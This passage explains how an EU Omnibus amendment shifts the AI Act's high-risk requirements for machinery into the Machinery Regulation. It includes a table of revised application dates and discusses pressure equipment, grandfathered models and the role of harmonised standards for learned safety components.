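The Omnibus also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Act originally listed machinery in Section A of Annex I, so its high-risk requirements would have applied directly, alongside the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where most of those requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers won't, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

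| What applies | Date before the Omnibus | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including assessment by a notified body | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| AI Act requirements for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act requirements for safety components of products in Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | None planned | By 2 August 2028 |

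The boiler may not benefit from this change. Its main hazard is pressure, and the Machinery Regulation does not apply to risks that a more specific EU law covers. Pressure equipment has its own EU directive, which remains in Section A. A neural network that operated the boiler's relief valve could therefore be subject to the AI Act directly, while the one that stops the press would have to meet similar requirements through the Machinery Regulation. If the boiler supplied heat to a city, the earlier date might apply, because Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

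A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk AI system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the AI Act's new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Plants often keep equipment for decades, so some learned components may remain outside these requirements for a long time.

Neither law forbids using a language model in a safety function, and neither sets a maximum probability of failure. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are voluntary European standards. A product that meets them is legally presumed to conform. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in preparing such standards for AI as one reason for postponing the AI Act's requirements. Until standards specific to AI in machinery exist, high-risk AI in a machine gets the same presumption if it meets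 the AI Act's harmonised standards. Notified bodies may have to assess learned safety components from January 2027, up to a year and a half before the added AI requirements apply. If ISO and IEC haven't finished TS 22440 by then, those bodies will also have no agreed specification for how much evidence a learned safety function needs.
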